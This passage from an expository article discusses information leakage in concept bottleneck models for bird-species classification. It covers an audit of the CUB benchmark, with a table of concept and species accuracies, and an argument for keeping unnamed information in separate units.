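Both versions classify every beak correctly if a score above 0.5 counts as "yes". But with leakage, the second stage can identify every bird by learning that 0.95 means a curlew and 0.85 an ibis. For curlews and ibises, this removes 1 bit of loss in predicting the species and adds only 0.08 bits, on average, to the loss in predicting the concept. If training minimises the sum of the two losses, it will favour the leak, and the score will encode the species as well as the concept it is named after.

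Suppose a person using the model looks at an ibis, sees that its beak is definitely curved, and raises the model's score for "curved beak" from 0.85 to 0.95. The model now misclassifies the bird as a curlew, even though the person's correction was accurate.

Marconato and colleagues point out that training on concept labels doesn't prevent leakage. They show that leakage is a failure of disentanglement, because a single score responds to more than one underlying factor.

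### Where the birds' accuracy comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for this problem in the standard test for such models, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 named concepts. A concept bottleneck model identified the species correctly 73% of the time, but classifiers given only the concepts people had marked in each photograph did so at most 37.5% of the time.

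This gap is only a rough measure of leakage, because only one person annotated each photograph and some of the annotations are wrong. A network may also detect legitimate differences of degree that a yes-or-no answer leaves out, such as how curved a beak is. But the concept labels used in training make leakage worse. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same labels, even if it shows only the bird's head. These species-wide labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet the bottleneck model matched the species-wide labels 95% of the time. It could hardly do that without inferring some concepts from the species, rather than the species from the concepts.

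Saralajew and colleagues then varied what each concept score could depend on and trained linear probes to identify the species from the scores alone.

| Concept scores based on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patches 33 pixels wide, also trained on species | 70.6% | 55% |
| Patches 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
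| Patches 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

The third row is the clearest evidence that training for prediction can make scores match their named concepts less closely. Training the same network to also identify species made its scores more informative about the species but much less accurate about the concepts. The fall from 72% to 43% is harder to interpret, because a small patch can also hide the shape of a wing, and changing the network may have had other effects.

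Rounding the scores to "yes" or "no" would stop the leak in the example with three birds, but not in general, because with 112 concepts the pattern of yes-or-no answers can identify a species. Rounding the bottleneck model's scores lowered the probe's accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

Using small patches also doesn't guarantee that a score depends on the right part of the bird, although locality was associated with better human understanding in the comparison of six vision models. Here, the networks often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. They could do this because the head is a good clue to the species, and every bird of a species had the same labels. Networks trained on annotations of individual photographs did this much less often.

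A concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score, reached 77% accuracy, but its scores were an even less reliable guide to its predictions. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed 19% of the time.

### Keeping the unnamed information separate

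*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having. People rarely know every concept a task needs, so a strict bottleneck will often be too inaccurate to use. Models that obtain their concepts automatically still tend to predict less accurately than unrestricted networks.

The proposal keeps the extra information separate from the part of the representation that a person corrects. During training, the model also has to predict the species with all the named concepts set to their true values. This encourages it to use those values as intended and to put only the information they lack in the separate part.

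Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 named concepts. A strict bottleneck identified the species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts almost equally well, and improved when people corrected its concept predictions. The two models gave weight to similar concepts. Of the five most important inputs for each species, they shared 4.3 on average, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starting points.

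This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. It's less convincing as a defence of interpretability. The model's extra 26 points of accuracy depend on unnamed units, so a user who corrects the model about the beak still can't find out what else it used to recognise the bird.
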